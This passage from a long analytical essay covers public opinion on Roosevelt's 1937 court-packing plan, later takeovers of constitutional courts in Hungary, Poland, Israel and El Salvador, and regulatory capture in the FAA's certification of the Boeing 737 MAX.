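| 24 February–1 March | 42 | 46 | 12 | |
| 20–25 March | 46 | 45 | 9 | Radio address; Hughes's letter came out during the poll |
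| 7–12 April | 44 | 46 | 11 | *Parrish* |
| 14–19 April | 40 | 47 | 13 | *Jones & Laughlin* |
| 12–17 May | 39 | 46 | 15 | |
| 19–24 May | 33 | 43 | 24 | Van Devanter's announcement and the committee's vote |
| 9–14 June | 36 | 49 | 14 | |

Roosevelt's radio address seems to have helped him, but only enough for a narrow lead in two polls in late March. Caldeira found that *Parrish* made little or no difference, and that support fell by less than five points after the labour rulings. The largest drop in support between two polls came in the week of Van Devanter's announcement. Most of the supporters the plan lost that week seem to have become undecided, since opposition also fell slightly. The committee voted on the same day as the announcement, so the polls cannot show which mattered more.

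These numbers do not fit well with the idea of a great public revolt. Barry Friedman, in *The Will of the People*, describes a "tacit deal" in which Americans let the justices keep their power once they had given way, and says that opinion then turned squarely against the plan. That order of events fits Congress, which rejected the bill only after the Court had begun to approve New Deal laws. But the plan never had majority support among the public, and opposition was only five points higher in June than in February.

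Many people agreed with Roosevelt about the Court but disliked his method. Cushman cites a November 1936 poll in which 59 percent wanted the Court to be more liberal in reviewing New Deal laws, though only 41 percent favoured limiting its power to strike laws down. In April 1937, 64 percent said they would support a constitutional amendment to make justices retire at some age between 70 and 75. An amendment would have been slower, and Roosevelt had warned his supporters against relying on one. The compromises were no more popular than the original bill. In May, 62 percent of those with an opinion rejected a version that would have added only two justices.

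*Fortune* magazine found that the plan reduced Roosevelt's support even among people who disliked the Court. Before the dispute, 15.2 percent of the Court's critics opposed him. By July 1937, 33.6 percent were counted as opponents. The comparison is rough, because the second figure may partly reflect views of the plan rather than of Roosevelt. If it is right, Roosevelt lost support beyond the Court's committed defenders, the group that produced most of the penalty in Driscoll and Nelson's experiments.

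### Who left the coalition

The Republicans held fewer than a fifth of the Senate's seats, so they could not defeat the bill without Democrats. Wheeler was the most damaging opponent. He had been the first senator to back Roosevelt for president in 1932, according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group. The group also quotes Carter Glass of Virginia, who called the plan "utterly destitute of moral sensibility". Wheeler was a progressive and Glass a conservative, so the opposition extended beyond Democrats who already disliked the New Deal.

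Some Democrats thought the bill unconstitutional, and others feared what a later government might do with the precedent. The Senate Judiciary Committee made the second argument to Roosevelt's own voters. It warned workers who wanted a Court that would uphold minimum wages that another president could use the same method to lower wages, and it warned farmers that they could lose their relief in the same way. Roosevelt had also told the party's leaders in Congress about the plan only hours before he announced it, so few had any stake in defending it.

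Democratic voters did not punish the rebels. In a September 1937 poll cited by Cushman, 73 percent of Democrats with an opinion said the administration should not try to defeat Democratic members of Congress who had opposed the plan. Roosevelt still campaigned against several sitting Democrats in the 1938 primaries, including Senators Walter George, Ellison Smith and Millard Tydings, all of whom had opposed him over the Court. All three won. He managed to remove only one prominent Democrat, John O'Connor, a congressman from New York. The failure of this "purge" showed other members of Congress that they could defy a popular president and keep their seats.

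In the November 1938 elections, the Republicans gained about 80 seats in the House and several in the Senate, although the Democrats kept both chambers. Republicans and conservative Southern Democrats then often voted together to block reform. The historian William Leuchtenburg argued that the Court fight had brought this coalition together and that the coalition held back major reform until 1964.

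The plan can explain only part of this. A sharp recession began in 1937 and lasted until mid-1938, and it would have cost the president's party seats even without the plan. Labour conflict also divided Democrats. Striking workers were occupying General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, when Roosevelt announced the plan, and many conservatives in his party blamed him for tolerating such strikes. Some of the unease predated both the recession and the plan. In the poll from November 1936, the month of the landslide, half of respondents wanted Roosevelt's second administration to be more conservative than his first, and only 15 percent wanted it to be more liberal.

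In May 1939, Gallup asked people to name the worst thing the Roosevelt administration had done. Relief spending came first with 23 percent, followed by spending policy in general with 16 percent and the farm programme with 12 percent. Only 5 percent named the Court plan. People could easily have forgotten a dispute from two years earlier, but the answers suggest that the economy contributed more than the Court plan to the Democrats' losses in 1938. The evidence of lasting damage from the plan is stronger in Congress, where senators broke with Roosevelt during the Court fight and gave it as their reason.

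### Whether the threat changed the Court

If Roosevelt's threat persuaded the justices to uphold the New Deal, he may have gained more from the plan than he lost. Contemporaries joked about a "switch in time that saved nine", meaning that Roberts had changed sides to protect the nine-member Court. Historians still disagree about the cause of the change. Externalists attribute it to political pressure, such as the 1936 election and threats from Congress, while internalists point to gradual changes in legal doctrine, better-drafted laws and better arguments by the government's lawyers.

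Roosevelt's announcement of the plan cannot explain the Court's decision in *Parrish*, because the justices voted on the case on 19 December 1936, seven weeks earlier. The vote was 4 to 4, with Justice Harlan Stone absent through illness, but everyone knew how he would vote. The Court then held back the decision until late March so that it would not seem to be giving in to Roosevelt.

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, tested whether Roberts really changed. They collected 334 cases from the 1931 to 1940 terms in which the justices disagreed, and estimated where each justice stood from how often he voted with the others. In their model, the probability that justice *j* joins the majority in case *k* is

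Φ(−α<sub>k</sub> + β<sub>k</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>)

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the justice's position on a line from liberal to conservative, α<sub>k</sub> captures how likely the case was to produce dissents, and β<sub>k</sub> captures which end of the line the majority came from. The function Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If Roberts starts to join majorities alongside the liberal justices, the model moves his θ towards theirs.

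Roberts moved sharply to the left in the term that began in October 1936. To date the shift, Ho and Quinn repeated the analysis with each of 61 cases as the possible turning point. The shift most likely came soon after the election and before the plan. They found no shift when they left out the 1936 term, which makes a gradual change unlikely. Better government lawyers do not easily explain the shift either, because Stanley Reed took charge of the government's Supreme Court cases in March 1935 and Roberts showed no movement in the cases Reed handled before the 1936 term.

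The election therefore seems to explain *Parrish* better than the plan does, though the model cannot measure anyone's motives. The plan could still have influenced the labour and Social Security rulings, since the Court heard those cases after Roosevelt had announced it. But opposition in Congress was already fierce by March, so the justices had reason to doubt the bill would pass. Roberts also moved back to the right within a few years. The lasting change came from Roosevelt's appointees, whose arrival had left Roberts as the most conservative member of the Court by 1940.

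### The four measures of backfire

The Senate blocked the plan, and the attempt backfired on three measures. Roosevelt lost allies in Congress who cited the plan as their reason for breaking with him. The Court kept its nine seats and all its formal powers, and the new retirement law made its members more financially secure. Congress has not changed the number of justices since.

Roosevelt would probably have had a friendly Court by 1940 without the bill, and he would have avoided the quarrel with his own party. Roberts was already voting with the liberals, and several justices were in their seventies. By February 1942, Roosevelt had appointed seven of the nine justices, and the Court no longer obstructed his economic programme. But most of the vacancies came from age and death, so the plan can't be credited with most of these appointments. It may have hastened Van Devanter's retirement,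 which opponents of the bill encouraged. It also delayed a vacancy, according to Cushman, because Justice George Sutherland, who retired in January 1938, would have left earlier if Roosevelt had not threatened the Court.

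## Court takeovers in Hungary, Poland, Israel and El Salvador

Roosevelt's court-packing plan failed in 1937 even though his party dominated Congress. Since 2010, governments in Hungary, Poland and El Salvador have taken control of their constitutional courts and then won the next election. Israel's government tried something similar in 2023 and met much stronger resistance. All four recent attempts were public, so visibility alone cannot explain why they ended differently.

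### Hungary from 2010

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won just over half the vote in April 2010 but more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to amend the constitution on its own. Until then, a committee with one member from each party in parliament had nominated constitutional judges, so a government needed some opposition support. Fidesz made the committee's membership proportional to seats, which let it nominate judges alone. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax on severance pay later that year, parliament barred it from reviewing most tax and budget laws. In 2011 Fidesz enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15 and gave parliament the right to choose its president. By 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

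Fidesz also cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled the cut unlawful in 2012, as Human Rights Watch recounts in *Hungary* (2026). By then others held many of the senior posts, and many of the dismissed judges took compensation instead of returning. In 2013 Fidesz abolished the age limit for constitutional judges so that five of its preferred judges could stay. Together, the two changes are hard to explain except as a way to keep friendly judges and remove others. Fidesz renamed the Supreme Court and used the reorganisation to end the term of its president, András Baka, who had criticised the government's plans for the courts.

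Tens of thousands of people protested in Budapest in January 2012, but the opposition was divided and had too few seats to block anything. Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, under electoral rules it had rewritten. In 2014 it did so with only about 45 percent of the vote. In 2022 it won 54 percent of the vote and 67.8 percent of the seats on a turnout of 69.6 percent, according to Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*. The EU began to withhold large sums over corruption and judicial independence only in 2022, about a decade after Fidesz gained control of the Court.

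Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Fidesz until 2024. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats and Fidesz 52, on a record turnout of 79.6 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026). The electoral system Fidesz had designed now favored Tisza, which took 70 percent of the seats with about 54 percent of the vote.

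Pollsters found little sign that the courts decided the election. Shortly before the vote, the polling company 21 Research Center asked people who wanted a new government to explain why in their own words. One in five named corruption, theft or Orbán's system of patronage, while 3 percent mentioned a lack of democracy and Western values (Népszava, *21 Kutatóközpont*, 2026). A week after the election, the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asked Tisza's voters a similar question. The most common answers were a desire for change or systemic reform, followed by dislike of Fidesz and frustration with corruption and mismanagement (ECFR, *Magyar's mandate*). Some of those who wanted systemic reform may have had the courts in mind, but the published summary does not count them separately.

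Another company, Medián, asked people why Fidesz had lost, which meant judging other people's motives as well as their own. According to Daily News Hungary, 49 percent of respondents cited corruption, 19 percent falling living standards and 15 percent lies.

The takeover of the courts may still have contributed indirectly. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box* lists frozen EU funds among the causes of Hungary's economic trouble, along with stagnation since the pandemic and high energy prices. Independent courts might also have restrained some of the corruption that angered voters. Polls don't capture either effect. Both would have taken most of 16 years to hurt Fidesz, and it kept its control of the courts during that time, so the takeover did not backfire much.

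### Poland from 2015

Law and Justice (PiS), a nationalist party, won Poland's October 2015 election with 37.6 percent of the vote. It had a narrow parliamentary majority and an ally in President Andrzej Duda, but could not amend the constitution. The outgoing parliament had given PiS a useful grievance by electing five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal just before the election, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only after the new parliament met. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new parliament chose five other judges, and Duda swore in four overnight, hours before the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five elections were valid.

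The government ignored that ruling and for a time refused to publish others. When the Tribunal president's term ended in December 2016, a judge chosen by PiS replaced him. PiS had gained control of the Tribunal in about a year, with a weaker legal position than Orbán's. Its complaint about the two early appointments was valid, but PiS used it to justify taking all five seats.

Taking over the other courts was harder. In July 2017, large crowds protested against bills on the Supreme Court and on the council that nominates judges, and Duda unexpectedly vetoed both. In December he signed his own versions, which preserved most of what PiS wanted. One of them lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 in 2018. This threatened the positions of more than a third of the judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, who kept coming to work.

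Poland's retirement law resembled Hungary's, but the EU acted faster. In October 2018 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the law while the case was pending. Parliament reversed the law within weeks, and the judges returned to their posts. In Hungary, the government had filled the judges' posts while they waited for a final ruling.

The EU then put financial pressure on Poland, starting in October 2021, when the Court of Justice fined it €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. From 2022, the European Commission also withheld about €35 billion in pandemic recovery grants and loans, pending changes to the disciplinary system. PiS replaced the chamber with another body, and the Commission kept withholding the money. In February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for up to €137 billion in funds for a new government, which had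 presented a plan for the courts but had changed few of the laws so far. The financial pressure therefore did more to give voters a reason to replace PiS than to change how PiS behaved.

PiS won the 2019 election with 43.6 percent of the vote, more than in 2015. In October 2023 it fell to 35.4 percent and lost its majority to an opposition alliance led by Donald Tusk. Turnout was 74.4 percent, according to the National Electoral Commission. Some of that loss probably came from the captured Tribunal's October 2020 ruling that banned abortion in cases of severe foetal abnormality. The ruling set off some of the largest protests since the end of communism, and PiS fell in the polls. This fits Patashnik's argument that people react when a policy imposes losses they can identify. But PiS had also governed for eight years, and inflation had peaked above 18 percent earlier in 2023, so the election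 result does not measure how much support PiS lost because of the takeover.

### Israel from 2023

Israel has no single written constitution and only one chamber of parliament, the Knesset, which the governing coalition controls. That makes the Supreme Court the main check on the government. In January 2023, days after Benjamin Netanyahu returned as prime minister, his justice minister proposed giving the coalition control of the committee that selects judges. The proposals would also have let a bare majority of the Knesset override the Court when it struck down a law, and stopped judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. Supporters argued that judges had taken powers that voters had not given them and had too much influence over the choice of their successors.

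Weekly protests began at once and continued for months. Technology companies warned they would move money abroad, and military reservists threatened to stop volunteering. In March the defence minister, Yoav Gallant, called for a halt because the dispute was harming the army. Netanyahu said he would dismiss Gallant, and crowds filled the streets that night. The next day the main trade union federation called a general strike that grounded flights. Netanyahu suspended the package within hours, and Gallant kept his job.

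The coalition returned with the part that looked easiest to defend, the law on reasonableness. The Knesset passed it on 24 July by 64 votes to none, with the opposition boycotting, even though more than 1,100 air force reservists had said they would stop serving. On 1 January 2024 the Supreme Court annulled the law by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the 15 judges also agreed that the Court could review the Basic Laws, which serve as Israel's constitution, in extreme cases. The attempt therefore left the Court with a clearer claim to the power the government had wanted to limit.

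In March 2025, during the war in Gaza, the Knesset passed a law replacing the selection committee's two bar association members with two lawyers, one chosen by the coalition and one by the opposition. The change was milder than the 2023 proposal because it gave the opposition a share of the new influence, but it still reduced the legal profession's role. Protests were smaller than in 2023. The law was to take effect only with the next Knesset, so no current judge lost a seat and opponents had no immediate loss to protest.

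Netanyahu's coalition lost its majority in the October 2026 election, winning 53 of the Knesset's 120 seats. It had held 68 in the outgoing Knesset, according to The Times of Israel's *With all votes counted, Netanyahu’s bloc has 53 seats, Eisenkot’s 48* (2026), which puts turnout at 77.9 percent, the highest in decades. The governing parties had won 64 seats in 2022, according to Financial Express' *Israel Election Results 2026 Live Updates* (2026). Eisenkot's opposition bloc won 48 seats and Arab-led parties won 19. The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026) reports that two leaders in Eisenkot's bloc had ruled out governing with the Arab-led parties, so Netanyahu's opponents had no workable majority.

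The press widely treated the vote as a referendum on Netanyahu, particularly after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the war that followed. This is reporters' judgement rather than survey evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the dispute over the courts decided the election. Better evidence that the court package hurt the coalition comes from a Channel 13 poll in April 2023, before the war, when the package dominated politics. The poll gave the coalition only 46 seats. The package probably did reduce the coalition's support at the time, but three years of war make it impossible to trace that effect to the 2026 result.

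### El Salvador in 2021

President Nayib Bukele was already very popular when his party and its allies won more than two-thirds of the seats in El Salvador's legislature in February 2021. The five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber had ruled against some of his emergency measures during the pandemic. On 1 May, in its first session, the new legislature dismissed all five, along with the attorney general, and appointed replacements the same evening. The constitution allows two-thirds of the legislature to remove judges for specific causes, but these judges had no hearing. They ruled that their removal was unconstitutional, and the government ignored the ruling.

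In September the new judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, although lawyers had long read several articles of the constitution as forbidding it. A new law also forced out judges who were over 60 or had served for 30 years, about a third of the total. The United States moved some aid away from state institutions and put the new constitutional judges on a list of people it accused of undermining democracy. Thousands of Salvadorans marched against the government in September, but the protests never threatened its majority.

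Bukele won the February 2024 election with about 85 percent of the vote, according to the electoral tribunal, and his party took 54 of 60 seats. Improved security is the most likely reason. After mass arrests of suspected gang members began in March 2022, the official murder rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 in 2021 to 2.4 in 2023. Those figures leave out some deaths, including killings by the security forces, but few Salvadorans doubted that the streets were safer. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Bukele's gain from the court takeover was unusually large, because he could not have run in 2024 without it.

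### Why the results differed

| | Government's position | Pace | Opponents with the most influence | Next national election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Two-thirds of the seats | Several steps, 2010 to 2013 | EU institutions | Won in 2014 |
| Poland | Narrow majority and a friendly president | About a year for the Tribunal, longer for other courts | EU institutions and Polish judges | Won in 2019 |
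| Israel | 64 of 120 seats | Months of public debate | Reservists, unions, technology firms, the Supreme Court | Lost its majority in 2026 |
| El Salvador | Two-thirds of the seats, with allies | One evening | Foreign governments | Won in 2024 |

Speed helped governments that could finish before opponents organised. Bukele's legislature needed one evening, and Duda swore in most of the new Tribunal judges overnight. Netanyahu's government, like Roosevelt's, announced its plan and then had to defend it for months. Orbán was slower still, but delay is dangerous mainly to a government whose majority might break, and his two-thirds majority left opponents little chance to stop him.

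Popularity mattered for a similar reason. Bukele could expect to win an election whatever he did to the courts, and Orbán had just won in a landslide. But Roosevelt's plan failed even though he had also won in a landslide, and PiS took over the Tribunal after winning less than two-fifths of the vote. Party discipline seems to explain those two cases better. Fidesz and PiS legislators voted with their leaders, while senators from Roosevelt's own party defeated his bill.

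Opponents of the takeover attempt in Israel could put pressure on the government within days, unlike those in the other three countries. Air force reservists volunteer for much of their flying, so a few hundred pilots can weaken the force by staying home. Many reservists also thought the Court protected them personally, because the International Criminal Court is meant to act only where national courts do not deal properly with suspected war crimes. The technology industry, which produces about half of Israel's exports, depends on foreign investors who value predictable courts. No group in Hungary, Poland or El Salvador had both a comparable stake in the courts and this much power over the government. In terms of the condition introduced earlier, nearly everyone noticed all four attempts, but it was far more likely in Israel that enough people would react.

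Outside enforcement worked best when it came early and concerned a specific legal breach. The EU saved the Polish Supreme Court judges' posts but never restored the Tribunal, and the Hungarian judges won their case too late. El Salvador is bound by the rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, but no outside body got the country's dismissed judges reinstated. These conclusions are tentative because four countries are too few to separate the factors. Israel, for example, differed from the others in the speed of the attempt, the size of the majority and the identity of the opponents.

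### How typical these cases are

*Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) distinguishes three ways to change a court's majority: expanding the court, emptying it of hostile judges, and swapping those judges for friendly ones. Hungary expanded its Constitutional Court and emptied its ordinary courts. Poland and El Salvador swapped judges. Israel's proposals fit none of the three neatly, since they would have left every judge in place and changed the Court as seats fell vacant. A list limited to enlargements would include Roosevelt and Orbán but miss Bukele, who gained more from his takeover than either of them.

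The best systematic evidence comes from Helmke's *The Origins of Institutional Crises in Latin America*, which covers clashes among presidents, legislatures and courts in 18 countries between 1995 and 2005. These crises were more common when the stakes were higher and when the attacker had more reason to expect success. Bukele and Orbán fit this pattern well. Both faced a court that could obstruct a large programme, and both had the votes to change the court.

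These cases fit less well with a later study, *Insecure Institutions* (Helmke, Jeong and Kim, 2022), which assembled data on judicial crises in the same number of Latin American countries since the return of democracy. *Insecure Institutions* argues that presidents who fear removal by a hostile legislature are more likely to attack the courts, because judges can influence whether those presidents stay in office. But Bukele's legislature was entirely loyal, and Orbán had no serious rival in 2010. Netanyahu is closer to the pattern, since he led a narrow coalition while on trial for corruption, although a prime minister faces different dangers from a president.

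Insecure attackers also complicate the evidence on backfire. If a president who is already in danger attacks a court and then loses power, observers may blame the attack for a defeat that was coming anyway. Observers may make the opposite mistake with the secure leaders in this section, whose re-election shows that they could survive the attack politically, because they might have won by even more without it.

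Latin American courts also have less public support than the US Supreme Court, the subject of most of the experiments. In Latinobarómetro surveys, trust in the judiciary across the region ranged from 20 percent in 2003 to 38 percent in 1995. If the penalty for attacking a court comes mainly from people strongly committed to it, as Driscoll and Nelson found in the United States, most governments in the region had little to fear.

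### Restoring a captured court

A new government that inherits a captured court can respect the judges' tenure, in which case its predecessor's appointees may block its programme for years, or remove them, which uses the method it condemned and gives the next government a precedent. Kosař and Šipulová's *Court-Unpacking* treats this as a distinct problem, and Poland and Hungary have now tried very different solutions.

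Tusk's government in Poland had a majority in parliament but too few votes to override a presidential veto. President Duda blocked its main laws on the courts by referring them to the Tribunal, which PiS's appointees still controlled. The government stopped publishing the Tribunal's rulings, as PiS had once done. In June 2025 Karol Nawrocki, the candidate PiS backed, won the presidency, so the government still faced a hostile president with a veto. It also had to decide what to do with well over 2,000 judges appointed through the council that PiS had taken over. Cancelling all their appointments could have cast doubt on a huge number of judgments in ordinary cases.

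Magyar had no such obstacle in Hungary. In July 2026 his two-thirds majority adopted a constitutional amendment that removed the president, Tamás Sulyok, and restored the age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. On 1 September the limit ended the terms of four judges, including the Court's president, Péter Polt. A fifth judge, the former Fidesz minister Csaba Hende, also lost his seat under the amendment, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*. Parliament then elected András Baka, the judge Fidesz had removed from the Supreme Court, as the country's president.

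The amendment also strengthened the Court by restoring its power to review tax and finance laws and its judges' right to choose their own president. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) welcome these changes in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, but object that an age limit is a poor way to identify judges with a doubtful mandate. They would have ended the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement, and given today's opposition a real role in choosing the replacements. Their rule would have removed more judges but on a more honest ground, since an age limit can remove a fairly chosen judge of 71 while keeping a party loyalist of 60.

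Instead, Tisza filled the seats alone. In July, parliament elected Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, two days after the party announced his candidacy. In September it elected five more judges by 137 votes to 6. One of them was to replace a judge whose 12-year term was due to end in November, according to Népszava's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság tagjait*. Fidesz boycotted both votes. Amnesty International complained that one party was choosing judges without consultation, just as under Orbán. But the candidates included the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch, and analysts quoted in Infobae's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes de la Corte* (2026) regarded all five as independent.

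The speed drew criticism even from people who wanted the courts repaired. The government gave the public five days to comment on the draft, although Hungarian law requires at least eight for an ordinary bill (Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary*, 2026). Sulyok asked for an opinion from the Venice Commission, which advises European countries on their constitutions. Its delegation was still discussing the timing of the vote with the government in early July (Council of Europe, *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary*, 2026). Human Rights Watch compared the new age limit to Fidesz's 2011 retirement law. One practical reason to hurry was that the government needed to show progress on the rule of law to recover frozen EU money.

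The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, objected instead that the amendment changed the balance of power in ways that would make it harder for Hungary to resist Brussels. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considered the removals dangerous but necessary.

Legal scholars have tried to define when such repairs are legitimate. In *‘Good’ Court-Packing* (2022), Tom Daly argues that changing a court's membership can sometimes be consistent with constitutional democracy. He treats legitimacy as a matter of degree that depends on the justification and the legal and political context, according to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*. Benjamin Garcia-Holgado likewise argues that court-packing does not always weaken democracy and that the goals of those behind it matter, according to a summary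 by the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Goals are a weak test on their own, because every government in this section claimed good ones. Kosař and Šipulová hold that politicians face limits on what they may do even when their cause is just.

Magyar has lost little support for acting openly. In July, Medián found that 68 percent of Hungarians were disappointed that he had named his first candidate for president without the promised consultation, while support for Tisza fell from 60 to 57 percent, according to Kauno diena's *Nepaisydami kritikos, Vengrijos įstatymų leidėjai greitai užpildė laisvą teisėjo vietą*. In November, Medián put Tisza at 55 percent and Fidesz at 16, according to Teraz.sk's *Tiszu by volilo 55 percent voličov, Orbánov Fidesz iba 16 percent* (2026).

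On 2 November the constitutional judges elected Sonnevend as their president in a secret ballot, according to 444's *Sonnevend Pál az Alkotmánybíróság elnöke, a testület iránti bizalom helyreállítását ígéri* (2026). Nine of the 15 judges had joined the Court while Orbán was in office, but five more will reach 70 by 2028, letting Tisza fill their seats too. Fidesz has already asked the Court to review Magyar's anti-corruption reforms and has said it will challenge other laws, which will give the new judges an early chance to rule against the government that chose them.

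## Capture without an open attack: aircraft certification and AI lawmaking

The governments that took over their constitutional courts acted in public, so their opponents knew what to oppose. Companies usually gain influence over a regulator more gradually, through arrangements that few outsiders follow. Aircraft certification in the United States is an unusually well-documented example, because two crashes led a congressional committee to collect about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), airlines and others.

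### How Boeing's employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA has to certify that a new airliner design meets its safety rules before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it appointed individual employees of the manufacturers to approve some of the work on its behalf. In 2005 the FAA issued a rule that let it authorise a whole company to do this. Boeing then selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA, whom the agency calls authorised representatives.

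An authorised representative examines a design or a test result, decides whether it meets the FAA's rules, and can approve it on the agency's behalf. The FAA keeps some decisions for itself, especially on features that are new or critical to safety, and it issues the final certificate. But it relies heavily on the company to tell it which features those are. The representative depends on the company for her salary and promotion.

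The 2005 rule therefore changed who appoints the people who do the checking and who sees the evidence. The FAA kept its mandate, its budget and its legal power to refuse a certificate. The change was public and lawful, but it involved no dismissal or repeal that opponents could rally against, and hardly anyone outside aviation paid attention.

### What the FAA did not learn about the 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and its managers were under pressure to cut costs and stay on schedule. The new plane had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS used data from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

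*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing kept MCAS from attracting attention. Boeing did not classify the software as critical to safety, a classification that would have led the FAA to examine it more closely. In June 2013 an authorised representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, so that Boeing could avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

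In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing that MCAS might activate repeatedly or act on faulty sensor data. His colleagues dismissed some of these concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. Both problems later contributed to the crashes.

Boeing also had the results of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, a condition he found "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result with the FAA, and no rule required it to. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the conditions in which MCAS could operate.

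### When the reaction came

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died, and a diver later died while searching for victims. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board.

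The Transportation Department's inspector general had criticised the FAA's oversight of delegation in 2011 and again in 2015. Congress nevertheless did what manufacturers wanted and passed a law that pushed the FAA to delegate more. President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency still let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did so on 13 March 2019. The House committee opened its investigation within days.

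The plane was still grounded 18 months later, and *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. Boeing suffered these losses because its planes crashed. If the sensors had worked, the same delegation would probably have continued to save the company time and money, and few people would have objected. In terms of the earlier condition, the possible loss (L) was enormous, but the chance that people would notice and understand the arrangement (q) stayed very low until the crashes.

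*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) observes that regulation has often followed a tragedy. It gives the example of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects and deaths and led governments to reform drug testing in the 1960s, decades before the 737 MAX. Reform after a disaster does little to deter quiet capture, because a company that underestimates the risk of disaster will also underestimate the risk of exposure.

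### Deception and capture

The House committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture", but much of the evidence about MCAS doesn't quite prove it. Boeing withheld information and misled officials, which shows the industry intent and action that Carpenter and Moss require for capture. However, a company can deceive a regulator that hasn't come to serve the company's interests.

The better evidence of capture concerns other design features. Several career FAA officials documented cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's request, overruled agency technical experts who had judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and in breach of the rules. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43 percent of respondents said the agency delegated too many certification activities to industry. About half believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear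 of retribution as one reason colleagues did not report problems. The survey dates from February 2020, so the crashes may have influenced the answers.

Delegation also makes it hard to tell deception from capture. The authorised representative who worried about MCAS in 2016 worked for Boeing but acted for the FAA. In a sense, someone acting for the regulator knew about the danger, but his position gave him more reason to tell Boeing than to tell the FAA.

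Delegation had a reasonable purpose, since Boeing's engineers knew its aircraft better than any official could. Aviation also became much safer in the two decades before the crashes, when the FAA was delegating heavily. So any capture of the FAA was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, meaning the public was still better off than it would have been without regulation. But Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since a compliant plane had crashed twice in less than five months.

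### How much authority Boeing got back

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with support from both parties. It required the FAA to approve each employee whom a company selects to act on the agency's behalf, and it made it illegal for the company's managers to interfere with those employees' work. Manufacturers also had to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The Act kept delegation but addressed the weaknesses that the crashes had exposed, particularly in appointments and access to evidence.

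The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The last two versions of Boeing's MAX were still uncertified and lacked such a system. In December 2022, two years after passing the Act, Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements, relaxing part of the reform for the company whose planes had crashed.

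On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. National Transportation Safety Board investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The failure was in manufacturing, so the 2020 reforms to design approval could not have been expected to catch it.

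The FAA responded much faster this time. It grounded 171 planes within a day and capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. This is a partial exception to the rule that the reaction follows the harm, because the accident injured a few people but killed no one. The FAA probably acted faster because of the earlier deaths, which had left journalists and members of Congress familiar with how oversight of Boeing worked and suspicious that it was still too weak.

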